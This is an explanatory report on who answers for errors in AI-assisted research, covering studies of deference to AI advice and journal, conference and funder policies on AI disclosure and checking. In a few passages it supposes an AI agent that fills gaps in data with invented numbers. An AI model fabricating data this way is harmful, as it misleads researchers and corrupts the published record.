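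The argument is a special case of conforming to an audience's known view, and it holds only if the audience expects people to agree with the AI. If her co-authors distrust AI, F is larger than O, and the same formula predicts that she will overrule the agent too often. Surveys of how observers assign blame can help estimate O and F, but people act on the blame they expect, so only experiments on decision makers can show whether they defer.

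### Radiologists whose AI results stayed on file

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decide for each one whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw results they thought came from a real AI program, but the researchers had chosen the results and made 12 of them wrong. In one of these sessions, the researchers said the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another they said the results would be deleted.

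| Cases where the AI was wrong | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers (4 cases labelled "normal") | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Unneeded scans (8 cases labelled "abnormal") | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |

Keeping the AI's results on record increased unneeded scans by 5.5 percentage points (p = 0.03), but the difference in missed cancers was not significant (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists were less willing to disagree with the AI when their disagreement would be recorded.

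This fits defensive reliance, but five radiologists reading eight X-rays make only 40 decisions per session, so 5.5 points is about two decisions. Wrong results also raised unneeded scans by 29 points when the radiologists thought the results would be deleted, compared with 35 points when they thought the results would be kept. Fear of the record can therefore explain only a small part of the deference, unless the radiologists felt judged in every session. They may have, because the researchers told them that a senior colleague would compare their performance with that of their peers.

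Bernstein and colleagues expect larger effects in real clinical work, where a mistake can lead to a lawsuit. That is plausible, but they haven't shown it. In another session, the program also drew a box around any area it marked as suspicious. Missed cancers fell to 20.7% even though the results stayed on file, a bigger drop than deleting the results had produced. Practice may explain part of that improvement, since the session with boxes always came last.

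Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's study of real bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that a lenient recommendation from a risk algorithm made judges about 50% more likely to be lenient in marginal cases. She suggests that judges expected less blame for a mistake if they had followed the recommendation. But judges who simply trusted the algorithm would behave the same way.

In the working paper *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked 410 online participants to estimate the value of a house. Some needed the figure to decide whether to sell, and others had to report it on a loan application that a lender would review. After making a first estimate, participants saw a lower one from an algorithm or an estate agent and could revise their own. When they didn't know how accurate the algorithm was, people reporting to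 a lender moved 72% of the way towards its figure, compared with 53% for people deciding whether to sell.

Aghazadeh and colleagues had not predicted this difference. They think people choose algorithms when they want to look objective. When the researchers told some participants that the algorithm was right 90% of the time, the difference nearly disappeared (65% against 70%). The algorithm's figure was always 6% below the participant's own, so borrowers may also have moved towards it because a lower valuation seems more honest on a loan form. The experiment also does not show that the extra reliance made their estimates worse.

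### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

In the 2025 mock-jury study, also led by Michael Bernstein, more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that, in the case of a stroke patient with bleeding in the brain, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved. That rose to nearly three quarters when an AI had found the bleed the radiologist missed, and fell to half when the AI had missed it too.

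The same mistake therefore looked much worse when the AI had given a correct warning. It's less clear that the radiologist was protected when the AI was also wrong, because the fall from 56% to 50% could easily be chance with at most about 260 people in each of the five groups, assuming they were equal in size. Telling participants how often the AI's "normal" results were wrong had a larger effect, reducing the share who sided with the patient from half to a third.

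All the stories involved a missed abnormality, so they cover only part of what a radiologist trying to avoid blame would need to know. None described a patient harmed because a radiologist accepted a false alarm, although a false alarm can also do harm if it delays treatment for a stroke.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a 2026 follow-up by the same group, gave 282 people one of two versions of a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI flagged. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when he read it once before seeing the result and once after. The 53% is close to the 56% in the earlier study's group without AI, so an independent first reading may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. However,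 the study can't separate the effect of reading before seeing the AI's result from the effect of reading the scan twice.

A scientist could do something similar by comparing the tubes with the sample sheet and recording the match before she opens the agent's table. If she later overruled the agent, she could show that she hadn't simply ignored it.

### Doctors who accepted or rejected a dosage

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how people judge doctors who accept AI advice and doctors who reject it. In their scenario, an AI recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. A doctor who rejects one dose gives the other. Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have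 made that decision. The analysis covered 1,356 US adults.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, and because scientists, like physicians, mostly answer to their peers.

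| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI, standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Followed the AI, nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Overruled the AI, standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Overruled the AI, nonstandard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(Tacconelli and colleagues print the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, but their confidence intervals imply 6.07.)

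Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of following the AI. In 2020, following the AI added 1.22 points with either dose, while giving the standard dose added 0.68, so following the AI protected a doctor more than following custom did. Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI became more common. By 2023, however, following the AI added only 0.42 points among US adults, though slightly different question wording may account for part of the drop.

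German physicians rated every decision above 5, but they judged a colleague most harshly for overruling the AI to give the unusual dose. The experiments included no doctor who worked without an AI, so they can't show whether having an AI makes doctors less likely to be blamed overall.

### A judge who released a drunk driver

Ozer and colleagues found a different pattern. In every version of their story, a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. The versions differed only in the advice the judge received. Some participants read that the judge had decided alone, while others read that an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended probation or prison.

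In the pooled results from two US samples (923 and 1,842 people), judges who agreed with the algorithm received more blame than judges who decided alone (by 9% of the scale), and so did judges who overruled it (by 6%). Blame did not differ significantly between agreeing and overruling, and the effects of advice from the algorithm and the probation officer did not differ significantly either. In a third sample of 1,423 people, the increases over deciding alone were not significant. Participants did blame the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less.

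If O and F are about equal, as these results suggest, a judge gains nothing by following advice she doubts. One possible reason is that people expect judges to use their own judgment. Participants who thought the judge should have relied less on the algorithm blamed her more for agreeing with it, though Ozer and colleagues call that analysis fragile. Blame for overruling the algorithm also depended on the audience, with participants who trusted experts most blaming the judge about 33% more than those who trusted them least.

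Professionals' fears may matter more than what the public would do. The doctors interviewed in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about legal risk when their assessments differed from an AI's. But one psychiatrist also expected to be blamed if he trusted the AI and a patient died. If a doctor fears blame whether he follows the AI or overrides it, that fear won't necessarily make him defer to it.

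### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this kind of trap. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with.

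Someone in a crumple zone gets blamed whatever she does. By the formula above, she has no particular reason to follow the AI, but no useful way to avoid blame either. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, makes a related argument about rules that require human oversight. He argues that people often can't do the oversight these rules assume, so the rules make flawed algorithms seem safe and shift responsibility to front-line staff. He wants agencies to show evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it.

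There is a good case for named responsibility in research. Someone has to answer for published work, because readers need a person who can produce the data and correct mistakes. Authors also have more control than most operators. A scientist who can't verify a gene table can postpone the paper or leave the table out, while a pilot can't stop in mid-air and a radiologist may have minutes to decide on a stroke patient's treatment.

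That reply works best for a senior author who chose the agent and controls the schedule, and badly for a doctoral student whose supervisor chose the agent and wants the paper submitted on Friday. If the student's name goes beside the analysis, she may take the blame for a decision that wasn't really hers.

### Rejecting good output and checking too much

Accountability can also make people rely on an AI too little. Aghazadeh and colleagues summarise studies of financial reporting in which people generally gave an algorithm's advice less weight than a human's, especially when they faced a high risk of inspection. An auditor who expects an inspector to ask about every figure may prefer a source she can explain.

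Rejecting good advice makes results less accurate. Suppose an agent classifies genes with 95% accuracy, and a nervous scientist replaces 100 of its answers with her own, which are right 80% of the time. If the agent was as accurate on those genes as on the rest, she raises the number of errors among them from about 5 to about 20, though a reader might approve of her independent judgment.

People can also check too much. Rechecking 500 genes by hand, at ten minutes each, would take her about 83 hours, and she could still miss the swap because every check would start from the same wrong labels. The ten-minute comparison with the sample sheet would probably find it.

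The radiologists deferred to the AI by ordering unneeded scans, so their deference was also a form of over-checking. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the radiology researcher Grayson Baird argues that when radiologists are afraid to disagree with AI, patients bear the burden of the follow-up tests. Something similar could happen in a laboratory that used an AI to screen manuscripts for errors and kept every warning on file. Authors would have good reason to investigate even silly warnings, because ignoring one that proved correct would look terrible.

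### Which effect to expect in research

Defensive reliance is probably weaker in most research than in radiology. A scientist answers to co-authors, editors and perhaps a misconduct inquiry rather than a malpractice jury, and few of them expect her to agree with an AI agent. Often they see only the table she approved, not a separate AI verdict. If the table's labels are wrong, blaming the agent is a poor excuse. Defensive reliance also involves suppressing a disagreement with the AI, and a scientist who hasn't opened the sample sheet hasn't formed one yet.

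The risk grows when a tool becomes the accepted way to do an analysis and its output stays on record. It grows further if the laboratory requires a written reason for overruling the agent but none for accepting its answer, because that rule raises O without changing F. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, supports a more even-handed rule, under which clinicians record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and "the system produced it" doesn't count as a reason.

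Scientists are more likely to reject good output when their colleagues or reviewers distrust AI, or when their own method is easier to defend than the agent's. They are more likely to over-check when they would be heavily blamed for missing a problem and nobody counts the hours spent looking for one. A head of department who asks "Did you compare the labels with the sample sheet?" is less likely to cause either problem than one who says only that the scientist will answer for any mistake.

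## What do journals and funders require of authors who use AI?

Most journals hold every human author responsible for AI-assisted work and require authors to disclose how they used AI. Many also tell authors to check AI output, but they rarely ask them to describe how they checked an AI's data analysis. Their stated penalties are mainly for hiding AI use or leaving obvious traces of unchecked text. Funders' AI rules are mostly for grant applications. In the United States, an unchecked error in an analysis could still count as research misconduct if the scientist ignored a risk she knew about.

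### Why an AI can't be an author

A few researchers listed ChatGPT as a co-author within weeks of its release in November 2022. *Nature* and *Science* ruled this out in January 2023, and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, did the same in February. COPE argues that an AI tool can't take responsibility for submitted work and, because it isn't a legal entity, can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements.

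The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, reaches the same conclusion from its definition of an author. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires an author to meet four criteria. She must contribute substantially to the design of the work or to its data, and help to draft the paper or review it critically. She must also approve the final version and agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that any questions about its accuracy or integrity are investigated and resolved. The agent that produced the gene table arguably meets the first criterion and could meet the second by drafting the results section. The ICMJE excludes it because it can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work.

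An agent has no job or reputation to lose. If an editor asked how it had matched the labels, it might reply in seconds and in more detail than a busy doctoral student, but the reply might repeat the original mistake. Its developer may also have withdrawn that version by the time anyone asks.

Journals sometimes list authors who died before publication and, like an AI agent, can't answer for their work. A surviving co-author can usually vouch for what the dead author did. A co-author can also vouch for an agent's work, but only after checking it, which the rule leaves to the human authors.

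A byline gives credit as well as responsibility, so leaving AI off it can mislead readers about who did the work. If an AI agent did the whole analysis and only five humans are listed as authors, readers will probably assume that one of the five did it. Journals rely on disclosure of AI use to correct that impression.

Agents4Science, an online conference that researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere held in October 2025, took the opposite approach. It required an AI system to be the first author of every paper, with humans as co-authors, and used AI systems as reviewers. It accepted 48 papers. Authors completed a checklist rating the AI's share of the hypothesis, experiments, data analysis and writing on a four-step scale, from almost entirely human to almost entirely AI.

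That checklist shows who did the work more clearly than an ordinary byline does, but not whether anyone checked the analysis. A reader who found swapped labels would still need a human to correct the paper. The organisers set up the conference to find out how well AI systems can do and review science, so it provides little evidence about whether journals could hold an AI to account.

### All the authors, or one of them?

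Under the ICMJE's fourth criterion, each of the gene paper's five authors answers for all of it, including the parts others did. The ICMJE adds that each author should know which colleagues answer for the other parts. The five would fail this test because none could have named anyone who had compared the labels. The ICMJE doesn't tell journals to ask authors whether they know this, though, and the five would probably discover the gap only if an editor or reader raised a question about the labels.

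The fourth criterion also applies mostly after publication. Authors promise to make sure that questions are investigated and resolved, which they can do without having checked anything beforehand. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* (2026, updated in June) applies almost the same wording to each co-author. A scientist knows about this promise before she starts an analysis, and early notice is one of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for careful thinking, but she can't tell from the promise whether anyone will ask about a particular table.

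ICMJE journals name one person, the corresponding author, who handles communication with the journal and, after publication, responds to criticism and requests for data. A reader who suspects an error, such as a swapped label, knows whom to write to, but that person may have had no part in the analysis.

Some medical journals give named authors specific responsibilities in addition to the general one. *JAMA* has long required at least one named author to state that they had full access to the data and take responsibility for its integrity and for the accuracy of the analysis. *The BMJ* asks for a guarantor, an author who takes responsibility for the whole paper. The JAMA Network revised its AI guidance in August 2026. *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), a notice from NISO, a standards organisation for publishers and libraries, quotes the network's principle that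 authors must answer for the accuracy of all content, whether an AI or a human produced it.

When a rule makes every author responsible, each may assume that another has done the checking, as the control-room participants seem to have done when a partner's check counted for both. *JAMA*'s rule reduces that risk by making a specific person responsible for the data. It won't help much if the person who signs is a laboratory head who has never seen the sample sheet. The rule may even lead the other four authors to check less carefully. No experiment has compared the two kinds of rule with real co-authors, so choosing between them is still a matter of judgment.

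### Text, images and data

Much of journals' guidance on generative AI is still about text and images. Most of the main policies now also cover data analysis, but usually more briefly.

In January 2026, the ICMJE revised its recommendations and added a section on AI (ICMJE, 2026). It asks authors to report AI used for writing in the acknowledgments, and to describe AI used to collect data, analyse data or make figures in the methods section. Authors should also explain their use of AI in the cover letter. COPE requires authors to disclose which AI tool they used to collect or analyse data, and how they used it. Cambridge University Press tells its authors to describe AI used for analysis as they would any other software.

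The *American Journal of Political Science* has a similar rule. *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*, by its editors Reiter and Berinsky (2026), requires authors to disclose any AI tool they used to prepare the manuscript or to do the research behind it. They must disclose this both in the paper and in a questionnaire at submission, and describe the specific tasks the AI performed.

*Science* at first banned all AI-generated text and figures, but it lifted the ban in November 2023. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) reports that authors could then use AI as a component of a study or as a writing aid if they disclosed it in the cover letter and the acknowledgments. However, Kennesaw State University's *AI Disclosure Requirements in Research and Publishing*, a table last updated in July 2025, still lists *Science* as having a complete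 ban on AI-generated text, 20 months after the journal dropped it.

Elsevier, which publishes *The Lancet* and many other journals, has a policy that treats using AI to prepare a manuscript separately from using it in research. The policy doesn't prevent authors from using AI to design a study, write code or analyse data, but they must describe such use in the methods section in enough detail for others to reproduce it, and give the tool's name, version and developer. AI-written code must meet the same standards of validity and reproducibility as any other code.

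Elsevier also bars authors from using generative AI to create or alter microscope images or scans that represent real observations. Authors can use it to draw a plot if the plot comes directly from the data by a reproducible method. Suppose the scientist turns the gene table into a heatmap, a grid of colours showing how active each gene was in each sample. Anyone who reruns the agent's code will get the same heatmap, with the same two labels swapped. The figure would therefore appear to comply, although it misrepresents the data. To find the error, a reader would need the sample sheet as well as the code.

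Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* sorts uses of AI by risk. Green uses, such as polishing the language, help with expression or efficiency and don't affect scientific judgment. Amber uses, such as finding patterns in exploratory data or recommending statistical tests, may influence interpretation and need human oversight, verification and disclosure. Red uses, such as generating analyses with AI and presenting them as human work, are not allowed.

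The category depends partly on what the scientist does. The gene table seems to be amber if she discloses the agent's role and verifies the result. But a use also becomes red when authors delegate their responsibility to the AI, and approving the table unread comes close to that. An editor who saw only the finished paper couldn't tell whether she had verified the table or approved it unread.

### Checking, and saying that one has checked

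ICMJE tells authors to review AI output carefully because it can sound authoritative and still be wrong, incomplete or biased. Its section *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, added in January, makes humans responsible for ensuring the accuracy of anything they produce with AI. The warning about errors may be more useful than the statement of responsibility, since only a warning led to significantly more checking in Kupfer's hiring study. But authors would have to read it before they do the analysis, and many probably look up a journal's rules only when they are ready to submit.

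The instruction to "review and edit" AI output also suits text better than data. A scientist who reads an AI-written paragraph can often spot and correct a wrong claim. But the swapped labels aren't visible in the gene table, so she could review the table carefully and find nothing to edit.

A few publishers describe the check more precisely. The *American Journal of Political Science*'s *AJPS AI Policy* requires authors to verify analyses as well as claims, citations and references. Springer Nature allows AI to help choose statistical methods and perform basic analyses, but expects researchers to validate the results and cross-check the AI's suggestions with other tools or an expert.

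Cross-checking would work well if the agent had recommended the wrong statistical test, because a statistician or a second program could catch the error. It would miss the swapped labels if the second program started from the agent's table. None of these policies requires or recommends that authors go back to a source the AI didn't process.

Authors who use AI to prepare a manuscript for Elsevier have to declare the tool, the purpose and the extent of their oversight. The publisher recommends a statement in which authors confirm that they "reviewed and edited the content as needed" and take full responsibility for it. Authors can paste in the same wording however long they spent on the review. Elsevier also advises them to keep records of their AI use and of how they reviewed the output, such as prompts, logs and drafts with tracked changes, which editors may ask to see. Authors who expect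 that request have more reason to check the output than those who only paste in the statement.

The declaration, however, covers only the preparation of the manuscript. When authors use AI in the research itself, Elsevier requires them to describe the tool in the methods section, but not to explain how they checked its work. The scientist would therefore have to describe her oversight if she used AI to rewrite her introduction, but not if she used it to match the labels. In that case, she could write: "We used an AI agent to match expression files to sample labels and to test for differences between the groups." If she added the tool's details, she could satisfy the disclosure rule without saying whether anyone opened the sample sheet.

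Springer Nature asks for an AI Use Declaration at the end of the paper. If the authors used AI in the research, they use the declaration to refer readers to the methods section and confirm that they take full accountability. For amber uses, human judgment must be "demonstrable". This could be a strong requirement if editors asked authors to demonstrate their judgment, but the guidance doesn't specify how they would do so.

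Publishers are making AI disclosure harder to overlook. JMIR Publications, which publishes medical and digital-health journals, already had an AI policy (JMIR Publications, 2023). Since October 2026, it has collected disclosures through a separate, compulsory question at submission and again at resubmission, and it publishes them with the paper. The question should catch authors who would have forgotten to disclose, but it comes after the analysis is finished, so it is unlikely to prompt many of them to recheck the data.

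ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* also ties its warning about misconduct to disclosure. If authors don't disclose their use of AI, the journal may need to take corrective action, and in some circumstances it may treat the omission as misconduct. The same page tells authors to check AI output but states no consequence for failing to. A scientist who checks every label but forgets to mention the agent could therefore be penalized, while one who names the agent in her methods section but never checks the labels faces no stated penalty, even though the first has done better science.

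A practical reason for this is that an editor can see whether a paper contains a disclosure, and a confession or a stray chatbot phrase can show that AI use went undisclosed. It is much harder to prove that someone didn't look at a file. Disclosure can also help with checking indirectly, because a reviewer who knows that an agent matched the samples can ask who confirmed the match.

### Penalties at arXiv and the AI conferences

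arXiv, a website where researchers in physics, computer science and other fields post papers before peer review, has the most specific penalty for unchecked AI output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, explained the rule in posts on X in May 2026. Research Information quotes him as saying that each author who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however the authors generated them.

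The penalty covers only part of that responsibility. 404 Media reports that arXiv will ban authors for a year if a submission contains incontrovertible evidence that they didn't check what a language model produced, and will impose an extra condition on their later submissions. Dietterich's examples of such evidence include references to papers that don't exist, a chatbot's offer to make further changes, and a note telling the authors to replace the illustrative numbers in a table with real ones. He argues that arXiv can't trust anything else in a paper that contains such evidence.

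According to Dietterich's posts, authors are responsible for mistakes in AI-written content, but are banned only when there is clear evidence that they didn't check it. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) gives the impression that any such mistake could lead to a ban. A swapped label isn't clear evidence of a failure to check, because a careful scientist can also miss one. The scientist who approved the gene table without reading it is therefore unlikely to be banned under this rule unless the agent left something obviously foolish in the paper.

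Under the earlier model of when a check is worth the signer's time, the ban adds a penalty only for errors that are visible in the text. It gives authors a good reason to read their references and remove chatbot remarks, but little extra reason to compare labels. One advantage of such a narrow rule is that moderators can apply it without investigating what happened in a laboratory, although integrity experts doubt that they can do even this at scale.

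The large machine-learning conferences differ on what authors must disclose. ICLR required authors submitting to its 2026 meeting to disclose any use of a large language model, and held them responsible for everything in the paper. It warned that violations could lead to rejection without review. NeurIPS, in its 2025 checklist, asked authors to declare language models only if they were an important, original or non-standard part of the core methods, and exempted writing, editing and formatting. The NeurIPS rule keeps disclosure focused on the research, but an author could reasonably think that using an agent to run a standard comparison between two groups was neither original nor non-standard, and not disclose it.

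### Grant applications and funded research

Funders can regulate both how people write and review applications and how scientists carry out the funded research. Most of their AI rules deal with applications.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued a notice in July 2025 that applied to grant applications from late September that year. Under the notice, NIH doesn't consider an application to be the applicant's original idea if AI substantially developed all or part of it, though limited AI assistance is acceptable. If NIH discovers substantial AI development after making an award, it can disallow costs, suspend or end the grant, and refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity. The notice also limits each lead researcher to six applications a year, because some people had begun submitting large numbers of them. It doesn't cover the use of an AI agent to analyse data under a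 grant.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is less strict with applicants. According to Kennesaw State's table, NSF encourages them to disclose AI use in the project description, and its reviewers may not use AI tools it hasn't approved. NIH bars its reviewers from using AI to analyse applications at all. The rules for reviewers are mainly meant to keep other people's unpublished ideas confidential.

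In September 2023, a group of UK research funders that includes Wellcome published a joint statement on generative AI. The funders ask applicants to use it responsibly and acknowledge any AI output in an application, and they tell assessors not to put applications into AI tools. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, published its own policy in September 2024. Applicants may use generative AI with caution, but assessors may not use it to assess applications.

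These rules deal with originality and confidentiality, so a scientist could follow all of them and still publish the swapped labels. A funder that points to them as its policy on AI in research has covered only the stage before the research begins.

The European Commission and the German Research Foundation (DFG) do address the research itself. The Commission's living guidelines on generative AI, first published in March 2024 and updated in April 2025, make researchers responsible for the output they produce with AI. The Commission also asks them to report which tools they used substantially, for example to interpret a data analysis. The guidelines aren't binding, and their main demand is again for transparency. A researcher could meet that demand by reporting that an agent had interpreted her data, without describing any checks.

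The DFG's statement of September 2023 asks researchers who publish results to disclose which generative models they used, for what purpose and to what extent. Only natural persons can be authors, and using AI doesn't release them from their duties under the rules of good research practice. The DFG counts the use of AI in funding applications as neither a strength nor a weakness. To protect confidentiality, it bars reviewers from using generative models to prepare their reviews.

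### The rules side by side

"Describe checking" in the table means more than a general statement of responsibility. The dates are when each body published or last revised its rule, if it gives a date.

| Body | Who answers for AI-assisted work | What they must disclose | Must they describe checking? | Stated sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE (2026) | All authors | AI in writing and analysis | No | Nondisclosure may count as misconduct |
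| COPE (2023) | All authors | AI in writing, images and analysis | No | Liability for breaches of publication ethics |
| Springer Nature | All authors | AI in writing and analysis | Judgment must be demonstrable for amber uses, with no set form | Prohibits red uses; no specific penalty |
| *Science* (2023) | All authors | AI in writing and research | No | Editors may decline the paper |
| Elsevier (2026) | Each co-author | AI in writing and analysis | Extent of oversight for writing, not for analysis | Possible rejection for invented references |
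| arXiv (2026) | Each author | Significant use of AI | No | One-year ban for clear evidence of unchecked output |
| ICLR (2026 meeting) | All authors | Any use of a language model | No | Rejection without review |
| NIH notice (2025) | Applicants | Restricts AI-written applications | No | Disallowed costs, loss of the grant, referral for misconduct |
| NSF (2023) | Applicants | Encourages disclosure in applications | No | No specific penalty |
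| UK funders (2023) | Applicants | AI output in applications | No | No specific penalty |
| European Commission (2025) | Researchers | Substantial use, including interpreting data | No | None; not binding |
| DFG (2023) | Researchers | Models used for published results | No | General misconduct rules |

COPE's guidance, as quoted by Oklahoma State University Library, makes authors fully responsible even for the parts an AI produced and "thus liable for any breach of publication ethics". An author therefore can't excuse a mistake just by telling an editor that the agent made it. But COPE only advises, so journals and universities decide the consequences of a breach.

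### When an unchecked error becomes misconduct

The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees misconduct cases in research that NIH and other US public health agencies fund. Its revised rule took effect in January 2025, and institutions had to comply from January 2026. The rule defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Fabrication is making up data or results. Falsification includes changing or omitting data so that the research record no longer represents the research accurately.

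A finding of misconduct requires more than a false result. Investigators must also show that the conduct departed significantly from accepted practice in the field, and that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Each must be more likely than not. Honest error isn't misconduct. The rule defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, so a finding of recklessness depends partly on what the scientist knew.

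The definitions have no separate test for AI, so investigators would have to apply them to cases like these, which are illustrations and not real decisions:

| What the scientist did | Likely view under the ORI rule |
|---|---|
| Compared the twelve labels with the sample sheet and overlooked the swap | Honest error |
| Approved the table unread, with no particular reason to doubt it | Careless, but probably not reckless |
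| Knew that the agent had invented missing values in earlier analyses, and published a new one without checking for them | Possibly reckless |
| Saw the swap and kept it because the result looked better | Knowing or intentional falsification |

The second case is typical of automation bias and the hardest to classify. A prosecutor could argue that everyone now knows AI makes mistakes, and that the ICMJE and the publishers have told authors so in writing. The scientist could reply that she knew about the risk of mistakes, but not of fabrication or falsification. Her reading of the rule seems better if the agent mixed up two labels, since people make that mistake too. It would be weaker if the agent had filled gaps in the data with invented numbers and she knew that such agents do this.

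Accepted practice may change too. If most laboratories routinely checked an agent's sample matching, skipping the check would look like a larger departure from accepted practice than it does now, but it still wouldn't be reckless without a known risk.

A test that depends on what someone knew gives a nervous scientist some reason not to read the agent's log, because she may find a warning that she then has to deal with. If she never opens the log, she can say she knew of no particular problem, though investigators don't have to believe her and can infer what she knew from emails or earlier incidents. But she also has a reason to do the label comparison and keep a dated note of it, since investigators must give due weight to credible evidence of honest error.

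German rules depend less on what the scientist knew. The DFG's procedures treat false statements as misconduct if a researcher made them intentionally or with gross negligence, meaning a serious failure to take the care that the situation obviously required. A scientist who published an agent's analysis without opening it might be grossly negligent even if she had never thought about the risk. Much would depend on how obvious the need for a check was. The need would be easier to call obvious for a ten-minute comparison of twelve labels than for a week-long audit of the agent's code.

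A misconduct finding also applies to a particular person, whereas the ICMJE holds every author responsible. All five authors would have to help correct the gene paper. If only one of them had previously seen the agent invent data, only she could have been reckless in the ORI's sense. The other four could also have been reckless if she had told them what she saw and they had let the paper go out without asking whether anyone had checked.

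## Do signatures and responsibility rules change what people do?

Journals' AI rules have so far had little measurable effect on whether authors disclose AI use, and none of the studies below shows that such a rule reduced errors in data analysis. Evidence about names and signatures in other settings is mixed. Signing peer reviews improved them in one trial but not in another, and naming auditors seems to have helped in Britain but not in the United States. Journals, conferences and arXiv now impose penalties, but mostly for forbidden AI use or obviously careless text.

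### How many authors disclose AI use

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals (70%) required authors to disclose AI use, and 1,529 had no policy that He and Bu could find. The estimated share of AI-written text grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

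They estimated that share by comparing the adjectives in abstracts with those typical of human and AI writing. Liang (2025) used a similar method to estimate that AI had modified up to 22% of computer science papers. This kind of method estimates the share across a large group of papers but can't identify individual ones, so it has no false-positive rate in the usual sense. Two other methods gave very similar trends (correlations of 0.94 and 0.98), but they also count words, so they could be wrong in the same way. The online detector ZeroGPT, which He and Bu ran on 30 abstracts a month, agreed less closely (a correlation of 0.66).

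He and Bu found that only 76 of 75,172 full texts published since 2023 disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025. They estimate that in early 2025, 40 papers showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed it.

That gap overstates how many authors broke a rule. Many journals exempt grammar checks, and the method can't distinguish sentences AI polished from sentences it wrote. He and Bu also didn't know when each policy began, so some papers may predate their journal's policy. About two thirds of the 76 disclosures appeared in journals with a policy, which is close to those journals' share of the whole sample. This gives no sign that requiring disclosure makes it more common, although 76 papers are too few to be sure.

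Publishers can compare the AI use they detect with what authors disclosed at submission. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a detector on 46,500 abstracts submitted to the ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). It flagged 23% of the 2024 abstracts. It also flagged 0.22% of abstracts submitted before ChatGPT existed, and at that rate only about 26 of the 2,749 flagged in 2024 would be false alarms. They don't report how much AI text the detector misses, so the true share could be higher. Fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use to the AACR, although disclosure was compulsory, according to a *Nature* sentence quoted by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

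Other studies counted only what authors declared:

| Study | Sample | Disclosed AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* | 82,829 manuscripts sent to 13 JAMA Network journals, September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7% |
| AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* | 25,114 manuscripts sent to 49 BMJ Group journals, April to November 2024 | 5.7% |
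| *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* | 2,046 published empirical articles | 2.5% |

These rates are much lower than those in the surveys that AlFayyad and colleagues cite, in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI in their work. Some of those researchers won't have used it on the paper they submitted, but underreporting probably explains most of the gap.

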